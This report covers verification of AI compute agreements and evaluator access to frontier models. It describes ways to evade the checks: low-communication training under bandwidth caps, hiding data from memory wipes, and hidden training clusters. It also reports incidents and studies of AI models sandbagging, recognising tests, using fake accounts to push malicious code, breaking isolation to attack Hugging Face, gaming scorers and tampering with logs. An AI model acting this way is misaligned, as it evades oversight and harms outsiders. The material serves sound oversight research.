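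Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 accelerators each. They measured the traffic between the servers and looked for a threshold that would separate training from inference.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with occasional updates | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
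| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

A threshold of 1 megabyte a second separated the two kinds of work, although images came close to it. But the monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also took readings only every 15 seconds, so a cheat could send short bursts between readings, up to a separate limit of 2 gigabytes an hour. A physical cap would not have these weaknesses.

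### Training that communicates less

Developers have their own reasons to reduce communication, since doing so lets them train across distant data centres. In a method called DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains separately for perhaps 500 steps before the copies combine their updates. A related method, SparseLoCo, also compresses the updates heavily. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with SparseLoCo, and its copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed to 1/146 of their 32-bit size.

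The same settings would greatly weaken the cap on a model with a trillion weights. An update would shrink from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which takes 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second. Thirty steps of ten seconds each take five minutes, so each round would take 51 minutes instead of five. The cap would therefore slow training by a factor of about ten instead of 10,000.

This estimate assumes that a method used on a model with 72 billion weights works equally well on one with a trillion, that a whole copy of the model fits in one rack, and that the cheater does not improve the method. If the copies could train for 300 steps between updates, the slowdown would fall to about two. If the cap were 1 megabyte a second, the slowdown would rise to about 90, which is within the target range.

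Nobody has published a direct test at frontier scale. The Covenant-72B run had only about 20 copies, whereas a frontier data centre might need thousands, and nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. SparseLoCo matched ordinary training in a controlled test, but the model had 2 billion weights and the run used 16 copies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers describes a simulation by Robi Rahman in which distributed training could produce frontier-level models. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments and covers clusters linked over the internet, not racks under a deliberately tight cap.

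Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test of DiLoCo is only mildly reassuring. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and its bursts still set off the alarm, but the simulated cheat did not try to hide them. The model they trained has 8 billion weights, so an update takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressed a hundredfold, the update could be sent in less than three minutes without exceeding the 1-megabyte limit.

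The cap works much better if the model is too big for one rack, because the intermediate results for every token then have to cross the capped cables. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses this in a design meant to stop developers from training models ten times larger than today's. It assumes a model with 60 trillion weights, which needs about 480 terabytes of memory during training. A rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so one copy fills 36 racks.

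Lucid Computing's design would also send incoming data to racks at random. Someone cheating who needed to reach a rack holding a particular part of the model would have to send the data 16 to 36 times on average. The company estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long, even with a generous cap of 125 megabytes a second. An AI research tool did the calculation, and nobody has built the system. The estimate depends on who decides which racks each router serves. If the operator could group racks holding the same part of the model, training might take only about 25 times as long.

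The design is not claimed to stop training of models that fit in one rack. A trillion-weight model would fit, since it needs about 8 terabytes by the same memory estimate.

### Wiping the memory

Low-communication training depends on each rack storing its training progress between updates. Periodically wiping the racks would erase that progress. But proving that a rack has erased everything is difficult when the verifier trusts neither the rack's chips nor its software.

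Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method that fills the memory with data the prover could not have saved space on:

1. The verifier sends a random starting number.
2. The rack uses it to calculate a very long series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.
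4. If the replies are correct, the prover reloads approved models.

The time limit stops a cheating prover from discarding some numbers to make room for secret data and then recalculating them on request. In Amodo Design's tests, a processor could perform about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, while recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes. The prover also has to fill all the memory at the same time. Otherwise it could move the secret data to one disk while wiping another.

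The verifier can use the 3/n rule for random checks to work out how many memory locations to sample. Suppose a cheater keeps one gigabyte of secret data in a rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. That is about 0.0074 per cent of the memory, so the verifier needs about 40,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding the data.

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and wiped an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured the speed of each part of the process on a server with H200 accelerators and scaled the results up to Nvidia's newer GB200, which nobody has wiped this way. It estimates that wiping the volatile memory of one GB200 tray, a drawer of accelerators in a rack, would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours with 15 terabytes of permanent storage included.

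The drives cause most of the delay. The one that Amodo Design tested was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes a second. Writing to several drives at once might help. Drives also contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach, and a prover able to rewrite a drive's internal software could hide data there. If Amodo Design's estimates are for each device, this could come to about 110 terabytes across a rack, enough to store more than 100 models with a trillion 8-bit weights each. Amodo Design expects to reduce the unwiped memory to less than one gigabyte with a minimal operating system, but that would not by itself clear the drives' hidden storage.

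A simpler solution is to keep drives out of the racks and load approved models from a shared store. Loading a one-terabyte model through the capped cable would take 28 hours, so the racks would need a fast channel that accepts only files whose hashes are on the approved list. Inspectors would have to guard that channel closely, because if it accepted the wrong file, new weights could bypass the cap.

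A daily 43-minute wipe would take a rack out of service 3 per cent of the time. After each wipe, a cheat would have to send in everything that distinguishes its secret model from the approved one, not just the latest update. At 10 megabytes a second, it could send at most 864 gigabytes a day, slightly less than a trillion-weight model takes up in 8-bit form. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model would arrive in 14 hours, leaving up to ten hours a day for training.

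*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that wipes would have to happen every few minutes, because a developer could split a model into small parts that work separately. At 10 megabytes a second, a 3-gigabyte part would arrive in five minutes. A rack can't be wiped every five minutes if each wipe takes 43 minutes, so the verifier would need a much tighter cap or another way to stop unapproved models from running.

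### Limiting each computation

The third method limits how much any single computation can use. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Reuter and colleagues define a property that they argue inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. They call such work compartmentalised. The prover first commits to a fixed copy of its software and model weights. It must then be able to divide all the traffic into pairs of an input x and an output y, so that the fixed copy turns x into y and

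- x is no larger than a
- y is no larger than b
- the computation takes no more than c operations.

The two sides choose the limits a, b and c to suit inference. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, so limit a could be quite small. The verifier samples pairs and has the prover replay them within the limits. It checks only sizes, computing power and whether the output matches, so it does not have to read the software or see the weights.

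Training does not fit within these limits because each step starts from the result of the previous one. For a model with one to a few trillion weights, that result can take up 10 to 20 terabytes, including the extra numbers that training needs. The result is not part of the fixed copy, and it would be at least 5 million times too large for the prover to supply as an input. The prover could recalculate it only by repeating all the training so far. Repeating a run on a trillion tokens would need a million times as much input as the longest prompt, and vastly more computation.

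The argument is convincing for anyone who tries to train a frontier model in the usual way. It is harder to show that no specially designed algorithm could get around the limits. A cheat could split each training step into millions of small computations, each of which might satisfy the limits, and send the results between racks. The limits on single computations therefore need a limit on total traffic as well. A bandwidth cap closes most of this loophole. With 1,000 racks capped at 10 megabytes a second each, moving 10 terabytes once takes about 17 minutes, while an ordinary training step takes ten seconds.

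Small changes to a finished model are also harder to rule out. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A 100-megabyte set is only 50 times larger than the longest prompt, so the margin is far narrower than for full training.

The mismatches a verifier tolerates in a replay could carry secret results between racks, just as they could carry stolen weights. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much information these mismatches could carry, which would help the verifier decide how much mismatch to tolerate.

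### What the prover gives up

These methods disclose very little. An inspector who checks for missing cables learns about the building's layout. A bandwidth limiter needs to measure only how much data passes, so the data can stay encrypted. The wipe reveals nothing about the models it erases. Compartmentalisation checks need hashes and replays, but the replays can run on the prover's own hardware.

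The inconvenience is much greater because companies often use the backend while serving users, for example to move the stored results of earlier tokens from one rack to another. They would have to rewrite their software to keep each conversation's results in one rack, or connect racks in small groups and cap the traffic between groups. They would also have to send tokens in a compact form. At 250 bytes a token, as in the earlier network tap example, a rack producing 720,000 tokens a second would need 180 megabytes a second, 18 times the cap.

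Lucid Computing's random routing also requires extra computation, because the next message in a conversation will usually reach a different rack, which has to process the whole conversation again. The racks also could not browse the web or run code themselves. They would send a request to an outside computer, which would perform it and return the result as a new prompt. Lucid Computing expects this to require only modest changes for ordinary text services, but to severely disrupt experimental work.

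A bandwidth cap is a problem for video mainly when the video is a model's input. Generating video takes so much computation that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured less traffic for short clips than for images. But an AI agent that watches a screen, or a model that controls a robot, may receive video continuously. If each stream uses 5 megabits a second, a cap of 10 megabytes a second per rack allows only 16 streams. A higher limit for incoming data would help these users, but it would also let a cheater send in new weights faster.

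### Whether the line will hold

The clear difference in traffic comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, generating those attempts, which is inference, can take most of the computing power.

A cheating developer could generate attempts on its declared chips and calculate the updates on a small hidden cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the simpler restrictions might hardly slow this kind of training. It assumes that 5 per cent of a developer's computing power is hidden, well above the AI Futures Project's range, and cites research suggesting that the most informative 5 per cent of attempts may be enough to learn from. Its author later became more optimistic that verifiers could develop strict enough checks at short notice.

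The hidden cluster would still have to get each new version of the model into the declared racks, and caps, wipes and the approved list would help prevent that. These measures would not prevent the cluster from training on an approved model's answers, because those answers are legitimate inference. A developer can also improve an AI agent without changing any weights, by having it write down what it has learned and including those notes in later prompts.

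Even a perfect separation of training from inference would leave many activities unrestricted. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing the share of computing used for each does too little to show whether a state is secretly developing or deploying AI. This matters particularly for the automated AI research that worried the signers of "Pacing the Frontier". Running thousands of AI agents to design better training methods is inference, so a rule that allowed only inference would permit their work until they needed to train a model.

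## What access evaluators need to a model

A rule may concern what a model can do or how it behaves, whatever hardware it runs on. An agreement might forbid the release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or require a company to keep its research agents under control. Network taps and power sensors cannot verify compliance with either rule. An evaluator has to examine the model itself, and the developer has to decide how much access to give.

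### From a chat window to the company's files

Early outside evaluators mostly sent prompts and read the answers, as customers do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this black-box access was too little. It compared it with white-box access, which covers the model's weights, the values it computes internally and the ability to train it further. There are many levels of grey-box access between the two, such as seeing the probability of each possible next token. The paper also described "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

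The table divides access slightly differently, by what the developer has to switch on or hand over.

| Access | Questions it can help answer | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can a customer get forbidden help from the product? | Very little |
| Interface without safeguards | Could the model give that help if the filters failed? | Someone misuses the unprotected model |
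| Reasoning traces and fine-tuning | Does the model plan to deceive? Does it have skills that it isn't showing? | Rivals learn to copy the model |
| Weights and internal states | Does the model recognise tests? Can the strongest attacks break it? | Theft of the model |
| Company records and staff | How did the company train the model, and does its monitoring work? | Loss of trade secrets and staff time |

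A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers often show customers only a summary, but some evaluators now get the raw trace. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, use internal models and see their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Access to the weights makes attacks far more efficient. Suppose an evaluator is looking for a string of 20 tokens that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are

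20 × 200,000 = 4 million

ways to change one token in the string. Through an ordinary interface, the evaluator has to try these changes one at a time. With the weights, a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model, gives a rough estimate of the effect of all 4 million. The evaluator then needs to try only the most promising few hundred. A model that survives this kind of search gives much better assurance than one that survives a few weeks of hand-written prompts.

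Even with a model's weights, an evaluator cannot tell which data the developer left out of training, or whether anyone reads the alarms from the developer's monitoring system.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum because such access produces concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The argument is good for rules about the product that customers use, but weaker for rules about what a model cannot do, because an evaluator who fails to find an ability may only have chosen the wrong prompts.

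Anthropic researchers compared levels of access directly in 2025. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. One failure is weak evidence. Searching the training data also helped the successful teams a good deal, so the result supports outside-the-box access as much as white-box access.

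Fine-tuning helps evaluators counter sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one team trained models to hide their skills and another tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training the model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored its full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. This hardly matters for a limit on dangerous abilities, because the evaluator wants the highest score the model can reach, regardless of why it scored lower before.

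### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator also needs to know whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had them rate how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test higher about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for human volunteers.

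Access to a model's internal states gives evaluators one way to investigate whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated audit included output from the model stating that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed internal signals associated with recognising tests, which they could not have done through the public interface alone, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some settings.

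A 2026 case is harder to interpret. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

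Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Repeating the test cannot settle this, since the models would behave well under either explanation. The incident also shows that access without safeguards can endanger outsiders as well as the developer. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

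AISI's pre-deployment tests suggest that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, with different access each time. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report, part of which argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from several claims:

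- The models probably have no strong abilities that they are hiding.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that it does not know about, affecting the models' behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the earlier claims were wrong.

Anthropic lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

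Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

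Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. Their reassurance also depends on what the models cannot do, so it will stop holding as the models improve.

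Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, though METR made small wording changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

The terms changed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives a METR team company laptops, desks and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can still require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Six METR employees took part at first, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR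 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

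Readers cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen the evidence, remained very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

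For an earlier review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and interviewed staff. For another, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report, it received answers to more than two dozen questions.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
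| Pilot report on sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Automated research, February 2026 report | Non-public material and answers to its questions | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report alone | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
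| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

More access did not consistently make METR more or less favourable to Anthropic, and the models and questions also changed between reviews.

Preparing material for outside evaluators can uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which a model might have reached the open internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling files for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9 per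 cent), and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. An evaluator might reasonably want to repeat part of Claude's review with a different company's model.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's other large case concerned a single event in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported that shortly afterwards METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. OpenAI then let in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

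About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to use a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. Before the investigation, the public did not know that so many agents had taken part. Prompting the finished model would not have revealed this, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and reasoning.

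OpenAI restricted the investigators mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its planned fixes. The investigators also could not use the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the test with different instructions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

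METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at list prices. OpenAI provided the processing, and METR took no payment. The three people contributed at most 18 working days in total, which would have cost $36,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day, less than a tenth of the cost of the processing. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient.

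Three people could not read all the transcripts, so AI models read them, which used most of the processing. The investigators mainly used an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case an AI analyst described an agent's behaviour without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the analyst had understated this on purpose. But an inquiry that relies on models related to the one under investigation would be seriously compromised if the models were hiding one another's misconduct.

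OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR's. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) discusses what the company still had not disclosed. The OpenAI investigators saw detailed evidence about one week, which suits an inquiry into a known incident. The team now at Anthropic can follow a question across the company, which is better for finding incidents that nobody has noticed.

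### Is the tested model the one in use?

A good test result means little if the company serves a different model from the one tested. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to a public chatbot ranking, where it came second. The version Meta released came 32nd when it was ranked later.

An evaluator with access to the files can prevent such a swap by hashing the weights during the test. Attestation, or replaying randomly chosen answers, can then show that the public service uses weights with the same hash. The hash should also cover the software, the company's standing instructions to the model, and the settings of any filters, because a model with the same weights can behave quite differently when given different instructions or a web browser.

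A less intrusive check needs only the public interface. The evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The differences may have been unintended, since companies compress models to save money.

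Llama's weights are public, so anyone can make a trusted copy for comparison. If a model's weights are private, an evaluator could save a large set of its answers during the official test and compare the service's later answers with them. The evaluator's prompts would have to look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest provider could send them to the tested model and everyone else's to another.

Developers also update their models often. A strict rule would require a new test whenever the hash changed, even if the update only fixed a spelling mistake in the standing instructions. An agreement would have to define which changes are too small to require a new test, and a series of small changes could still add up to a different model.

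### Testing weights that never leave

Casper and colleagues suggest a way to give evaluators most of the benefits of white-box access without giving them a copy of the weights. In what they call "de facto white-box" access, evaluators run their programs on the developer's machines and get the results back. This lets them inspect internal values, run attacks and fine-tune the model. The developer can also bring evaluators into a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks.

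These methods protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. An evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret, especially if they concern making pathogens. A secure enclave, the protected part of a processor used in confidential computing, can hide each side's material from the other:

1. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave proves by attestation that it has loaded that program and nothing else.
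3. The developer sends in encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

The non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. The pilot used a small public model and a public set of questions as stand-ins, so it showed that the procedure could work without putting a frontier model's weights at risk. A research prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran standard safety tests on Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. Its design also lets a user check later that a service is running the model that passed, which would combine the test with the identity check.

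The size of the result limits how much can leak. A total score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values and carries about 10 bits. A pass or fail for each question carries 1,000 bits, and the model's full answers carry far more. An evaluator who gets only the score cannot see why the model failed or follow up odd answers, which is often how evaluators find problems nobody thought to test for. Enclaves therefore suit repeated, standard tests better than open-ended investigation. A developer that also owns the machine could attack the chip physically, so a neutral host would be safer. Rival states would probably want the sealed audit environments described earlier.

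### What the law grants

The European Union gives a regulator the clearest legal right to examine a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

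Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, evaluators should get suitable access to the model's internal values and reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as enough time, staff and computing power. Developers of the riskiest models should use independent outside evaluators, but can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody qualified. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

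Federal testing of AI models in the United States has relied on voluntary agreements with companies, so evaluators see what each company agrees to show them. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed its first agreements in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, to test their models before and after release. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise focuses on published plans and incident reports.

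In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies also promised to use outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should measure. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with "auditors or evaluators", which could cover an accounting firm checking paperwork as well as a team like METR's. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

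### Grading the audit

"Independently audited" can mean many things, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from level 1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to level 4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A review like METR's in October could not reach level 4, however good the reviewers were, because it relied on a single document whose contents Anthropic chose.

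Developers have long objected to deeper access. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the hidden-objective experiment also counts against it. Developers' fear of theft is better founded, but de facto white-box access addresses much of it. It gives less protection to the secrets that Anthropic redacted in November, because a visiting researcher can remember them without copying anything.

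Outsiders worry that evaluators who depend on a company for access may go easy on it. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. METR's refusal of OpenAI's money removes one source of pressure, but METR still needed an invitation to get access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, the first team has less room to be lenient.

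## How much intrusion different agreements need

How closely a verifier must inspect a data centre depends on what the owner has promised. An example site might have 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity and renting for $2 an hour. In racks of 72 at $4 million each, the hardware is worth about $5.6 billion. At the usage rate of the earlier example fleet, the site handles 8.5 billion requests a day. If it switched entirely to training, it would pass 10^25 operations in three days.

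The table compares three promises the owner might make. Figures marked "estimated" are calculated from component prices or small tests, because nobody has installed any of these sets of checks at a site this large.

| | (a) Report training runs above 10^25 operations | (b) Only serve users | (c) Run only tested models, and not for banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest checks that could work | Chip count, power meters, a program that recognises training, confidential reporting by staff | No fast network between racks, a cap of 1 megabyte a second per rack, cable inspections | Hashed outside traffic, a list of approved models, 10,800 random replays a day in a sealed audit environment |
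| What the verifier learns | Number of chips, electricity use, when the site trains | Building layout, volume of traffic | Hashes and verdicts |
| Equipment cost | Unknown | Unknown | $41–61 million in the first year (estimated) |
| Delay and downtime | No measurable slowdown (measured on up to eight accelerators) | None after installation (estimated); lost business unknown | 10–100 milliseconds per answer (estimated) |
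| What it would miss | Slow, disguised runs; the best disguises escaped 13–57% of the time (measured in small tests) | Fine-tuning, and models that fit in one rack (estimated) | Up to 2.4 million banned requests a day (estimated) |
| What a stricter set would add | Replays of the reported training, $17.5 million a year (estimated) | Daily memory wipes, $52 million a year in lost computing time (estimated) | An agreed filter on every request (cost unknown) |

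The table covers only this site. Under any of the three agreements, the verifier would still need satellites, customs records and informants to look for secret sites.

### Reporting large training runs

A duty to report is the easiest commitment to check, partly because a developer gains little by breaking it. The duty does not limit what the developer can train, so a modest chance of detection and a fine may be enough to deter violations. A state hiding a military model has much more to gain, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

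A developer would need about 9,600 of the site's accelerators to reach 10^25 operations within a month. If the rest were serving users, the program that recognises training would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment, so the run would roughly quadruple the number of alarms. A developer willing to take a year would need only about 800 accelerators. The alarms they triggered could go unnoticed among the false ones, especially if the developer kept moving the job from machine to machine.

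Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings and similar signals would be enough to classify work if a determined state tried to disguise it. They suggest giving the verifier temporary access to the code so it can collect correctly labelled examples from the site. This would improve the classification program but require a brief, deep disclosure.

None of these checks would confirm the size of a reported run. A developer could report 10^25 operations after using three times as many. Replaying random stretches of training between checkpoints would make such underreporting much riskier. A replay cluster with 1 per cent of the site's computing power would cost $17.5 million a year, and it would need access to the weights and the training data.

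### Serving users only

For the second promise, the verifier can ignore what the chips compute and limit how much they send one another. Scher and Thiergart's version divides a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside that can carry text but not training updates. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. The example site would have about 780 such groups. A single group would take about six years to reach 10^25 operations of training, so the danger is groups working together.

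A cap of 10 megabytes a second per rack would slow training by an estimated factor of ten, even with the best low-communication methods, but the site could still pass 10^25 operations in 29 days. A cap of 1 megabyte a second would slow training 90-fold and stretch that to roughly 260 days, but it would also hurt the service. At the example fleet's rate of use, an average rack takes in almost 0.8 megabytes of prompts a second, so the cable could carry ordinary text but would be overloaded at busy hours, and the site would have to send images and video elsewhere.

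The 90-fold slowdown would also fall to about tenfold if the copies of a model could train ten times longer between updates. A verifier could guard against this by adding daily memory wipes. At 1 megabyte a second, only 86 gigabytes can enter a rack in a day, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. A cheat therefore could not reload the whole model before the next wipe.

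*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further. It would allow limits on the chips' own speed and memory bandwidth. If no method gave the treaty's governing body enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. That would waste $4.8 million a day at this site, so the owner would probably accept the wipes instead.

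### Tested models and permitted uses

The third agreement combines two rules, one much harder to verify than the other. Cankaya notes that checking whether a model is on an approved list is mechanical, while deciding whether an answer shows a banned use takes judgement.

The equipment is fairly cheap for a site this size. Scaling the earlier estimates gives about $0.4 million for network taps, €22.5 million for disks to store a year of traffic, $12 million for three racks of audit computers and $6 million to $26 million for sealing the site. Counting a euro as a dollar, the total is 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the value of the hardware, close to Cankaya's 1 per cent ideal. This total excludes guards, inspectors and engineering, and depends on three racks being enough.

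Cankaya calls the secret use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to defend against, and reasons that a system able to detect it could also detect unapproved models and hidden training. But as with the earlier fleet, 10,800 checks a day that find no violations would rule out only large-scale misuse, in this case more than about 2.4 million banned requests.

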